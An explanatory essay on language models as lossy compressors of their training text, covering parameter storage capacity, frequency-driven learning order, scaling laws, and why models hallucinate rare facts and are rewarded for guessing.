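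The lossless claim is correct, but it describes an imagined archive that nobody stores. About 96% of that archive's bits are code and 4% are weights, and a company that releases a model releases only the weights. People who download the model can therefore restore the training text only as far as the weights contain it.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge weights can hold by training networks on invented biographies. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from lists of known length. These details come to about 48 bits per person, and because they are random, a network can reproduce them reliably only if it has stored them. Networks of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times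 during training. At that rate, a network of 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people. After some further training, the networks could also answer questions about the people, so they had stored more than fixed strings of words.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on favourable conditions. Capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only a hundred times in training. Rounding the finished weights to 8 binary digits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Useless text had a much larger effect. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and each fact still appearing a hundred times, the networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special marker was put in front of the useful passages, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia,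 they stored half as much. Web text contains a good deal of junk, so a real model probably holds fewer facts than the 2-bit figure implies.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a somewhat higher estimate from data with no facts or grammar. Their examples were strings of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained exactly 704 bits. They trained a network on a set of strings, then calculated how many bits they would need to encode the set using the trained network's predictions. The reduction from the original size is the amount the network has stored. If a thousand strings, or 704,000 bits, can be encoded in 4,000 bits after training, the weights must hold the other 700,000.

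As Morris and colleagues added strings to the training data, networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored more, until the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no data. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since gradient descent may miss settings that would store more. The experiments also shed some light on double descent, because the error on new examples peaked roughly where the information in the data matched the network's capacity, and fell once there was too much data to store. One theory is that a network that can't store every example separately has to use what the examples have in common.

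*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they know, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Converting that range into an amount of knowledge is harder. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But Lu and others, cited in the 2026 paper, estimate that storing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. The two collections are different, but such a large gap suggests that nobody has a reliable count of how many bits of knowledge ordinary text contains.

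Comparing a model with its training text doesn't require such a count. If the measured range of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter still applies at 70 billion parameters, the weights can hold between 17.5 and 31.5 gigabytes, or at most about one bit for every sixty of the 15 trillion training tokens. The code in the imagined archive, which contains whatever the model couldn't predict, was 3.7 terabytes, so even a network that used its entire capacity for storage could keep less than 1% of it. The weights are therefore a lossy record of the training text as a whole, although some passages may survive word for word.

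The weights, despite their small size, can shorten the text by more than 90% because a pattern takes up room in them once and saves bits every time it occurs. In the same way, the 10 bits used to store the share of "centimetres" saved 189 bits over a thousand choices.

### Distance from a theoretical bound

A lossy compressor works well if it discards only what its purpose doesn't require. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this for language models using information bottleneck theory. At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers for each token, called a representation. The paper estimates how much a representation reveals about the text up to that point, called its complexity, and how much it reveals about the text that follows, called its expressivity. It scores how well a model compresses by dividing expressivity by complexity. A representation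 that carried ten units of information about the earlier text and six about what follows would score 0.6. The maximum is 1, because the network computes the representation from the earlier text alone, so expressivity cannot exceed complexity.

The theory has been disputed. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small image classifiers first learn about the right answers and then discard irrelevant information about their inputs. According to the theory, this second phase produces good generalisation. Others later found that networks could generalise without this phase, and that whether it occurred could depend on which non-linear function the network used.

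Conklin and colleagues applied the measure to saved stages in the training of OLMo2, a family of open language models, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, expressivity rose first. Complexity then fell as the loss levelled off, and the models moved towards the bound. The 1-billion-parameter model never came close to it. Across 47 open models from six families, the compression ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. The amount of information in the representations about which of two answers people prefer had a higher correlation, 0.76. The compression ratio did not predict scores on the one benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions.

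Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data, but their evidence only partly supports the word "optimal". They acknowledge that the bound they use is looser than the true information bottleneck. They also approximate the text before and after a given point with one to four tokens, because longer sequences occur too rarely to count. With four tokens, some models appear to cross the bound, which is impossible, so the estimates must be noisy.

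The measurement also concerns what a network retains of its input text, whereas Morris and colleagues measured what the weights retain of the training data. A network could discard irrelevant detail from its input and still have stored many training passages exactly. The correlation with benchmark scores is good evidence that discarding such detail goes along with ability, at least among open models, but it is only indirect evidence about how faithfully the weights copy the training data.

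### Is a language model a blurry JPEG?

The best-known version of the lossy claim is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. The floor plan of a house gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored a single image for parts of the page that it judged similar, including the three labels. The wrong numbers were easy to miss because they were printed sharply. Chiang compares ChatGPT to such a copy of the web, compressed to a hundredth of its size, and regards its false statements as the same kind of error.

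If anything, the comparison to a compressed copy overstates how much data a network can store. Seventy billion parameters might hold 31.5 gigabytes, which is less than a thousandth of 45 terabytes. The comparison also explains why a model can paraphrase a page that it cannot quote.

The designers of JPEG chose to discard slight variations in colour because the human eye hardly notices them. Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that the training objective determines what a language model discards: pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, and post-training shifts the criterion towards what people prefer. Neither criterion is the same as keeping what is true or important. A detail that matters a great deal to a reader can have almost no effect on the average loss.

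The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to the comparison a week later in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (Computational Complexity, 2023). He argued that a JPEG is meant to look like one particular picture, while a language model only has to produce one of the many good versions of an encyclopedia article. He compared training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes randomness from the text, as a factory removes water from the juice, and generation adds fresh randomness.

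In the precise form of Fortnow's version, a program describes a set of possible articles, of which the real one is a typical member. The length of the program plus the number of bits needed to pick the real article out of the set roughly equals the article's Kolmogorov complexity. If the set has 1,024 members, picking one takes 10 bits. Replacing those 10 bits with random ones gives a different article that is just as good. Arithmetic coding works the same way. The decoder restores the original four tokens from the twelve digits in the earlier example, but if it is given random digits, it generates new text according to the model's probabilities.

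*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) applies this idea in a method that conveys a chatbot's answer through questions. It notes that text, unlike an image, usually has no single correct version for a copy to match. The method therefore has to preserve only the answer's content and usefulness, which in some cases takes fewer than ten bits.

A commenter on Fortnow's post replied that Chiang's comparison still works if the "original" is the knowledge in the web's text rather than its exact words. This seems right. Fortnow's comparison suits wording, since one phrasing can replace another without loss, while Chiang's suits facts such as a room's area or a person's birth date, where a random replacement is an error. In Fortnow's terms, the ideal set contains only correct articles, but the set that a real model describes also contains plausible wrong ones. He acknowledged that real systems would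 fall short of the ideal and sometimes make mistakes.

In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho compares probabilities before and after compression instead of comparing individual texts. Compression can go wrong by making something probable in the original improbable, or by making something improbable probable. The second change is a defect in an image file, but in a language model it also makes new sentences possible, because a model that gave probability only to its training examples could only repeat them. By this account, hallucination and generalisation are the same kind of departure from the data, and Cho thinks the useful question is which ingredients of training lead to desirable departures. His division can't separate the two by itself, since a new true sentence and a new false one both count as improbable things made probable.

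Chiang wrote that his comparison of language models to JPEGs would no longer apply if models began to produce text as good as their training text, since repeatedly saving a JPEG only makes it worse. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can now improve models through their own answers, because the checking program supplies information that the weights did not contain, whereas resaving a picture adds no such information. By Chiang's test, the comparison no longer applies where such checks exist. It still holds for an isolated fact that the weights have lost, which a model cannot recover by generating more text.

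## Why are common patterns learned first and best?

A network's weights can hold only a small part of its training text, and gradient descent has a limited number of steps to fill them. Both limits favour patterns that occur often. Each training example changes the parameters slightly, so a pattern that many examples share has the largest total effect on them. When capacity is short, storing a common pattern usually saves more bits than storing a rare one. The number of examples that share a pattern mainly affects how soon the network learns it, while limited capacity can keep the network from learning it at all.

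### How frequency sets the pace

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately oversimplified case in which every pattern has its own parameter. The loss is an average over the examples, so a pattern that occurs in a fraction π of them contributes to the gradient in proportion to π. With a step size of 1, each step closes a fraction π of the remaining gap between the parameter and its best value, so after t steps (1 − π)ᵗ of the original gap is left.

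For a pattern that appears in one of every ten examples, gradient descent closes 99% of the gap in 44 steps. For a pattern that appears in one of every thousand, it needs about 4,600 steps, and for one in 100,000, about 460,000. Larger steps would speed up learning of the rare patterns, but if they were too large, the common pattern's parameter would overshoot.

In a real network, patterns share parameters, so it also matters whether the examples change those parameters in the same direction. Suppose the training text has a thousand sentences like "Ada Brown was born in Leeds", each about a different person. All of them raise the probability of a place name after "was born in", but only one raises the probability of Leeds after Ada Brown. Andrew Lampinen explains in the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* that a solution that applies to more cases gets "more frequent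 and more consistent gradient updates". He also cites work by Saxe and Sodhani, who found that when a network has several ways to solve a problem, the one it learns fastest tends to dominate. Once the shared solution has lowered the loss, less gradient is left for memorising single cases.

### Strong modes before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the order of learning exactly for deep linear networks. These networks lack the non-linear step that puts bends in the curve, but their training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

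Suppose a network has to list the properties of various animals and plants. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns called modes, each with a strength s. The strongest mode might separate animals from plants, since that distinction helps predict many properties of every item. A weaker mode might separate birds from fish, and an even weaker one might separate robins from sparrows.

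For a single mode, the mathematics comes down to two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, whose product u has to reach s. The gradient changes a in proportion to b(s − ab), and b in proportion to a(s − ab). Both start near zero, so each slows the other down at first, and later each speeds the other up. If they start out equal, then in suitable units of time

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Starting from u = 0.001, a mode of strength 10 gets halfway to its final value at time 0.46, and a mode of strength 1 does so at time 3.45. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only 0.25% of its final value. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to a mode's strength, and the network learns the modes in a series of sudden improvements separated by plateaus.

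If the middle layer of these networks is too small to represent every mode, the only stable outcome of training keeps the strongest modes, which are also the ones learned first, and drops the others. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a non-linear network trained on 32 items arranged in a hierarchy, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, added noise to the training data. The real pattern then appears as a few strong modes and the noise as many weak ones. Error on new cases falls while the network learns the real modes, then rises again when it starts to learn the noise. Networks can also take longer to fit random labels than real ones, because randomising the labels spreads the same total signal over many weak modes, each of which the network learns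 slowly.

A real pattern can also be so weak that it disappears in the noise, and then a network cannot learn it however long it trains on the same data. Lampinen and Ganguli calculated that a network could still learn such a pattern if it learned a related task with a stronger signal at the same time. A network may therefore learn a rare pattern better than its frequency would suggest if the pattern resembles a common one.

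### Slow waves before fast ones

A pattern can also be common in the sense that it holds over a wide range of inputs. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on the sum of ten sine waves, which went through 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the range of inputs. The network fitted the slow waves first. It did so even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, and so accounted for a hundred times as much of the squared error. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias. (They also call the number of cycles "frequency", which has nothing to do with how often a case occurs in the data.)

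One explanation for spectral bias is that a change to the weights usually affects neighbouring inputs in similar ways. On a slow wave, neighbouring examples have similar targets, so they tend to change the weights in the same direction, whereas on a fast wave many of these changes cancel out. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows with the square of the number of cycles, so a wave with 50 cycles would take a hundred times as long to learn as one with 5. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

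Rahaman and colleagues also added noise to the targets for handwritten digits. Slowly varying noise made the network worse on new images, but rapidly varying noise hardly affected its best score, because the network had learned the digits before it began to fit the noise.

The experiment with unequal amplitudes indicates that how easily the network can represent a pattern matters, as well as how much of the loss the pattern accounts for. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the network's fit to the fast waves much more than its fit to the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves need more finely tuned weights.

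### Optimisers that change the order

These calculations assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a variant called Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, which cancels much of the effect of frequency. In the oversimplified case above, π drops out of the update almost entirely. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with both methods and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

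Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, goes further. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a simplified version of Muon learns all modes at the same speed in deep linear networks. The weak modes have less distance to cover, so they finish first. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon also learns rare associations better than Adam in language models.

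This speed may come with worse generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues taught a small linear network one mapping from four numbers to four answers, using seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. With plain gradient descent, the network also gave correct answers for the other 35, so it had found the shared mapping. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 perfectly and did badly on the rest. Whether anything similar happens in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 is an open question.

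Plain gradient descent therefore tends strongly to learn common patterns first. Developers can weaken this tendency by choosing another optimiser, but no optimiser removes the limit on how much a model can store.

### Where limited space saves the most bits

Suppose a pattern occurs f times per million tokens, saves b bits each time and takes c bits to store. Storing it saves f × b bits per million tokens, or f × b / c for each bit of space it occupies. To make the compressed text as short as possible, one should rank the patterns by f × b / c and store them from the top until the space runs out. If a lower-ranked pattern occupied space that a higher-ranked one could use, exchanging them would shorten the text further. (The rule can be slightly off at the very end, where the next pattern may not fit into the space that is left.)

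The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the three quantities interact.

| Pattern | Uses per million tokens | Bits saved per use | Bits to store | Bits saved per bit of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" often follows "of" | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The capital of France | 5 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| How to add two numbers | 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| A minor poet's birthplace | 0.001 | 10 | 20 | 0.0005 |

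The poet's birthplace saves ten times as many bits per use as the rule about "of", but it ranks last because it rarely comes up. The method for adding numbers ranks below the capital of France because it takes so many bits to store. But a general rule can be large and still be far smaller than a list of its results. There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and storing all the answers separately would take more than a billion bits.

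How much a limited store can cover depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Suppose a million facts follow the same law and each takes the same space. The top n facts then cover a share of all occurrences equal to (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / S, where S is the same sum over all million facts, about 14.39.

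| Facts stored | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The 10,000 most common facts are 1% of the total but account for 68% of the occurrences, and storing another 10,000 adds only five percentage points. The long tail of 990,000 facts outside the top 10,000 accounts for the other 32%, though each of these facts is rare. A model that knew only the top 10,000 would score 68% on a test that asked about each fact as often as it appears in the text, but 1% on a test that sampled all the facts equally.

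### A theory of syntax and knowledge

Pan and colleagues formalized this reasoning as the Syntax-Knowledge model and tested it. Each sentence in the model combines a piece of knowledge, such as Alice's date of birth, with a way of expressing it, such as "was born on" or "entered the world on". They assume that syntax has a fixed number of parameters, while knowledge keeps growing with the amount of text.

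Pan and colleagues assume that knowledge grows by a process that statisticians describe as a restaurant, where each customer is a sentence and each table is a cluster of knowledge. A new customer either joins a table, with a probability roughly proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. Popular tables therefore become more popular, and in the long run the i-th most popular has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when new tables appear more readily. They also assume that each sentence corresponds to exactly one pair of knowledge and syntax, and that a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities only slightly.

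From these assumptions they derive a limit on the excess loss, which is the part above the unavoidable minimum. For an ideal learner that has seen N sentences, the average excess is at most about

A/N^(1−α) + B/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. A depends on how complex each cluster of knowledge is, and B on the complexity of the syntax. If α is 2/3, a thousand times as much text reduces the syntax term a thousandfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. Every sentence gives practice in syntax, whereas a sentence about Alice's birthday does nothing for the facts about anyone else.

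A second theorem concerns an ideal model, designed with exact knowledge of how the data arise and limited only by its C bits of memory. Pan and colleagues assume that the error on a cluster of facts shrinks exponentially with the memory given to that cluster, so the first few bits help most. The best division gives more memory to more common clusters and none to those below a certain frequency. The excess loss is then proportional to 1/C^(1/α − 1), so quadrupling the memory halves it when α is 2/3.

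The experiments used 400,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as university and employer, and 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Some people appeared far more often than others. Early in training, the loss fell for people of every frequency, as expected if the network was learning the templates. After that, it fell sooner for people who appeared often than for those who appeared rarely. Larger models learned rarer people, but each model size had a frequency below which it failed. A model with 7.2 million parameters failed on people who appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. Since more training didn't help, limited capacity explains the failure better than too little training does.

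The amount of information to store also mattered. Small models learned a person's field of study, which has few possible values, more easily than attributes with many.

In the most telling experiment, everyone appeared equally often. The loss stayed almost flat as the models grew, then dropped sharply at a critical size. When the frequencies were unequal, the loss fell smoothly. So at least in this invented world, the distribution of frequencies determines how the loss falls as models grow.

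Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Small models could not answer questions about rare facts even after sufficient training, and larger models had a lower frequency threshold. This is the most direct evidence that the threshold exists in real text, although Pan and colleagues only approximated each fact's frequency, using a measure of the answer's popularity.

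### From frequencies to scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters or more data. In practice the loss often follows a power law, in which each doubling of parameters or data reduces it by the same percentage. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive such laws without separating syntax from knowledge. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, that the model learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most used is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+γ).

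After a network has learned n quanta, the quanta it hasn't learned account for a share of uses proportional to 1/n^γ. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters P, and the excess loss falls as 1/P^γ. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, n grows more slowly than the amount of data D, and the excess loss falls as 1/D^(γ/(1+γ)).

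These exponents are the same as Pan and colleagues' when 1 + γ = 1/α. Both sets of exponents come from calculating how much of a power-law list lies below a cut-off, so their agreement is not independent support for either theory.

Michaud and colleagues built a test case from 500 versions of the parity puzzle, each with a hidden group of three switches out of a hundred. Even with Adam, the networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single version dropped suddenly at a certain network size or amount of data, but the average over all 500 fell smoothly. If language works the same way, a model can acquire an ability abruptly while its overall loss declines steadily.

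The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss of the six smaller models fell as 1/P^0.083, but the largest didn't fit the trend and Michaud and colleagues left it out. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, so the theory fits only if most tokens depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters by how each would change the weights of the smallest model. Many clusters were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

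Later work has questioned some details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantum model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives the power law of frequencies from an assumption about how data points cluster, instead of assuming it directly. His theory suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

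The estimates for real text also disagree. Pan and colleagues infer from their loss curves that the frequencies of pieces of knowledge in FineWeb-Edu fall with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5, compared with 1.08 for Pythia's training text. Halving the excess loss would take four times the capacity at an exponent of 1.5, but about 4,000 times as many parameters at Pythia's exponent. The texts differ, and part of the gap may arise because Pan and colleagues subtract an unavoidable minimum loss before fitting. Neither group checked its estimate by counting how often facts occur in the text.

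### How far does real text fit the model?

The frequency argument explains why even small language models write grammatical sentences, why moderately sized models can name capital cities and use common programming idioms, and why much of what a larger model adds is rarer knowledge. It also helps explain how a model handles a passage that nobody has written before, since most of the patterns in it are old and common.

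This explanation assumes that text resembles a list of separate patterns, each with its own frequency and resources needed to learn it, and nobody has proved that it does. "Paris is the capital of France" could count as one fact, as an instance of a pattern about capitals, or as part of what a model stores about Paris. A pattern has no definite frequency until someone decides where it ends and the next begins. Someone who decides this after seeing what a model has learned can always draw the boundaries so that the learned patterns are common. Explanations by simplicity have the same circularity. Patterns also build on one another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their quanta may form a hierarchy, in which case a model might not learn a frequent skill until it has learned a rarer one that the skill depends on.

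Pan and colleagues' theorems describe ideal learners, and a model trained by gradient descent may use its capacity less efficiently. A power law in the loss doesn't show that the theory is right either, because other researchers have derived power laws from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, without assuming a list of facts. A good way to test such theories against each other is to compare training data in which all facts occur equally often with data in which some occur more often than others. Researchers can control these frequencies in invented biographies, but not in text from the web.

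## Why do models get rare facts wrong?

A network that has lost a rare fact usually still has the common pattern the fact belongs to. It may have no trace of an obscure chemist's birthday, but it has learned what a date looks like and where one goes in a sentence, so its reply contains a date. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral thesis. All three got the title and year wrong, but the titles they gave would suit a computer scientist, for example "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games".

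### Why the reply contains a date at all

Suppose a network is predicting what follows "Ada Brown was born on" and has stored nothing about Ada Brown. It was trained on thousands of similar sentences about other people, so it can predict that a date comes next. If all 365 dates are equally common, it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 1/365, for a loss of about 8.5 bits. Moving half of the probability to "I have no idea" would raise the loss to 9.5 bits, because those words almost never follow "was born on" in the training text. Pretraining therefore penalizes admitting ignorance. A program that samples from these probabilities will produce a date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

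A language model can use the same probabilities to predict text and to write it, but the two tasks are judged differently. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" has made a good prediction. But if a model makes up a whole sentence about who ate what, where and when, the sentence is almost certainly false, however likely each word was.

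When a model guesses, it leans towards the more common answers. *RPDR*, a 2026 paper on answering questions about obscure subjects, notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones, and treats this confusion as a frequent source of hallucination.

### What went wrong in the Xerox machines

Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a faulty copier concerns this kind of error. Kriesel, the computer scientist who investigated the machines, reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the reuse of similar-looking patches also turned a 65 in a table of costs into an 85, and that the false 8 had the same small dent as the real 8s on the page. One machine made the same errors on every scan of the floor plan, while another produced different wrong numbers each time, much as DeepSeek-V3 produced three different birthdays.

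People noticed the errors on the floor plan because one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. They noticed the errors in the table because the numbers should have been in ascending order and weren't. Hallucinations can sometimes be detected in a similar way, because a model that is guessing often gives inconsistent answers to related questions.

The technical account corrects two details of the story. Kriesel blames an eight-year-old bug in Xerox's software, not the JBIG2 file format. JBIG2 also has a lossless mode, which reuses patches but stores the differences between each patch and its replacement, so the original digits can be restored. According to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, Xerox said the fault affected scanning, not photocopying.

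The lossless mode also shows that the comparison is weaker than it looks. Xerox could fix its machines because storing the differences takes a modest amount of space. A language model's weights can't store the differences for its whole training text, because they can hold less than 1% of the information its predictions leave out. The correct number was also always on the page being scanned, whereas a fact that a language model gets wrong may never have been in its training text, in which case compression didn't lose it.

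### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a pretrained model will make up some facts even if it has unlimited capacity and its training text contains no errors. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much one has not seen.

Suppose the training text states somebody's birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give the same person's birthday. The chance is almost the same for the next birthday statement in new text of the same kind, so about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave.

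A pretrained model imitates the frequencies in its training text, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will also be new. The text contains no evidence about the right dates for these, so 364 in 365 of them will be false, or 19.9% of all the birthdays the model writes. With enough capacity, the model could store the 200 birthdays that appear once in the text and get them all right, because their number only serves to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text.

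Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ with 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ with a million. With a thousand, it is below zero and guarantees nothing. They also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it could be, since in the 100-million-example case some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

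Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration. δ is the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the model rates as more probable than a certain threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

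The result also requires the facts to be arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the training text reveals them. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 follows from a rule, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. The questions must also come up as often as they did in training. Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an assumption about these probabilities, the bound becomes trivial once there is enough training text.

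Some errors occur because the model doesn't use a suitable method, even though it isn't missing any facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it can't read the letters directly from its input. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

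Models also invent references, though the theorem gives little reason to expect this, because a published article usually appears in several places, such as library indexes and its authors' CVs. For example, a court fined two lawyers $5,000 for a filing that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, which would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that small models failed on people they had seen hundreds of times. Chiang's comparison is therefore a better fit than the theorem for a reference that the model saw and lost, since the theorem suits facts that the model never saw, such as a birthday.

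### Does accuracy follow frequency?

If both explanations are right, a model should be more accurate on facts that appeared more often in its training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) tested this by counting, for each question in several quiz collections, the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

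Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap between common and rare facts has not closed. In a test in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an open model released in 2024, wrote short biographies. A much smaller share of its claims was correct for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones. The paper's method reduces the risk of copying protected text by keeping the large model's output close to that of a small one. This lowered accuracy further for rarely mentioned people, because the small model could supply few facts about anyone.

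In November 2026, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* reviewed earlier work and concluded that significant gaps persist in larger models, though the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024. Recent evidence on the strongest models is thin, partly because their developers don't publish the training text, so outsiders can't count how often it states a fact. Average scores can also hide failures on rare facts if most test questions concern well-known subjects, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation methods obscure such failures.

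A model's tendency to produce common text can cause errors even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. McCoy and others showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding procedure is the same. The model seems to have often produced a likely sentence instead of the one the letters spelled out.

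McCoy and others repeated such tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and needed fewer steps, when the correct answer was a probable text. Step-by-step work can evidently overcome much of the bias toward probable text, and models have become far better at such work since o1. It still can't supply a birthday that the weights don't contain, because the model has nothing to work the date out from.

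### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training teaches models, to some extent, to admit that they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages them from doing so more often. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

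Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets 4 right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60 but also gives 36 false answers. Developers who train and select models for the number of correct answers will end up with the second one.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would lose 3 points on average by giving it, so it does better to decline. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the same model would gain 0.2 points on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the others still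 rewarded guessing.

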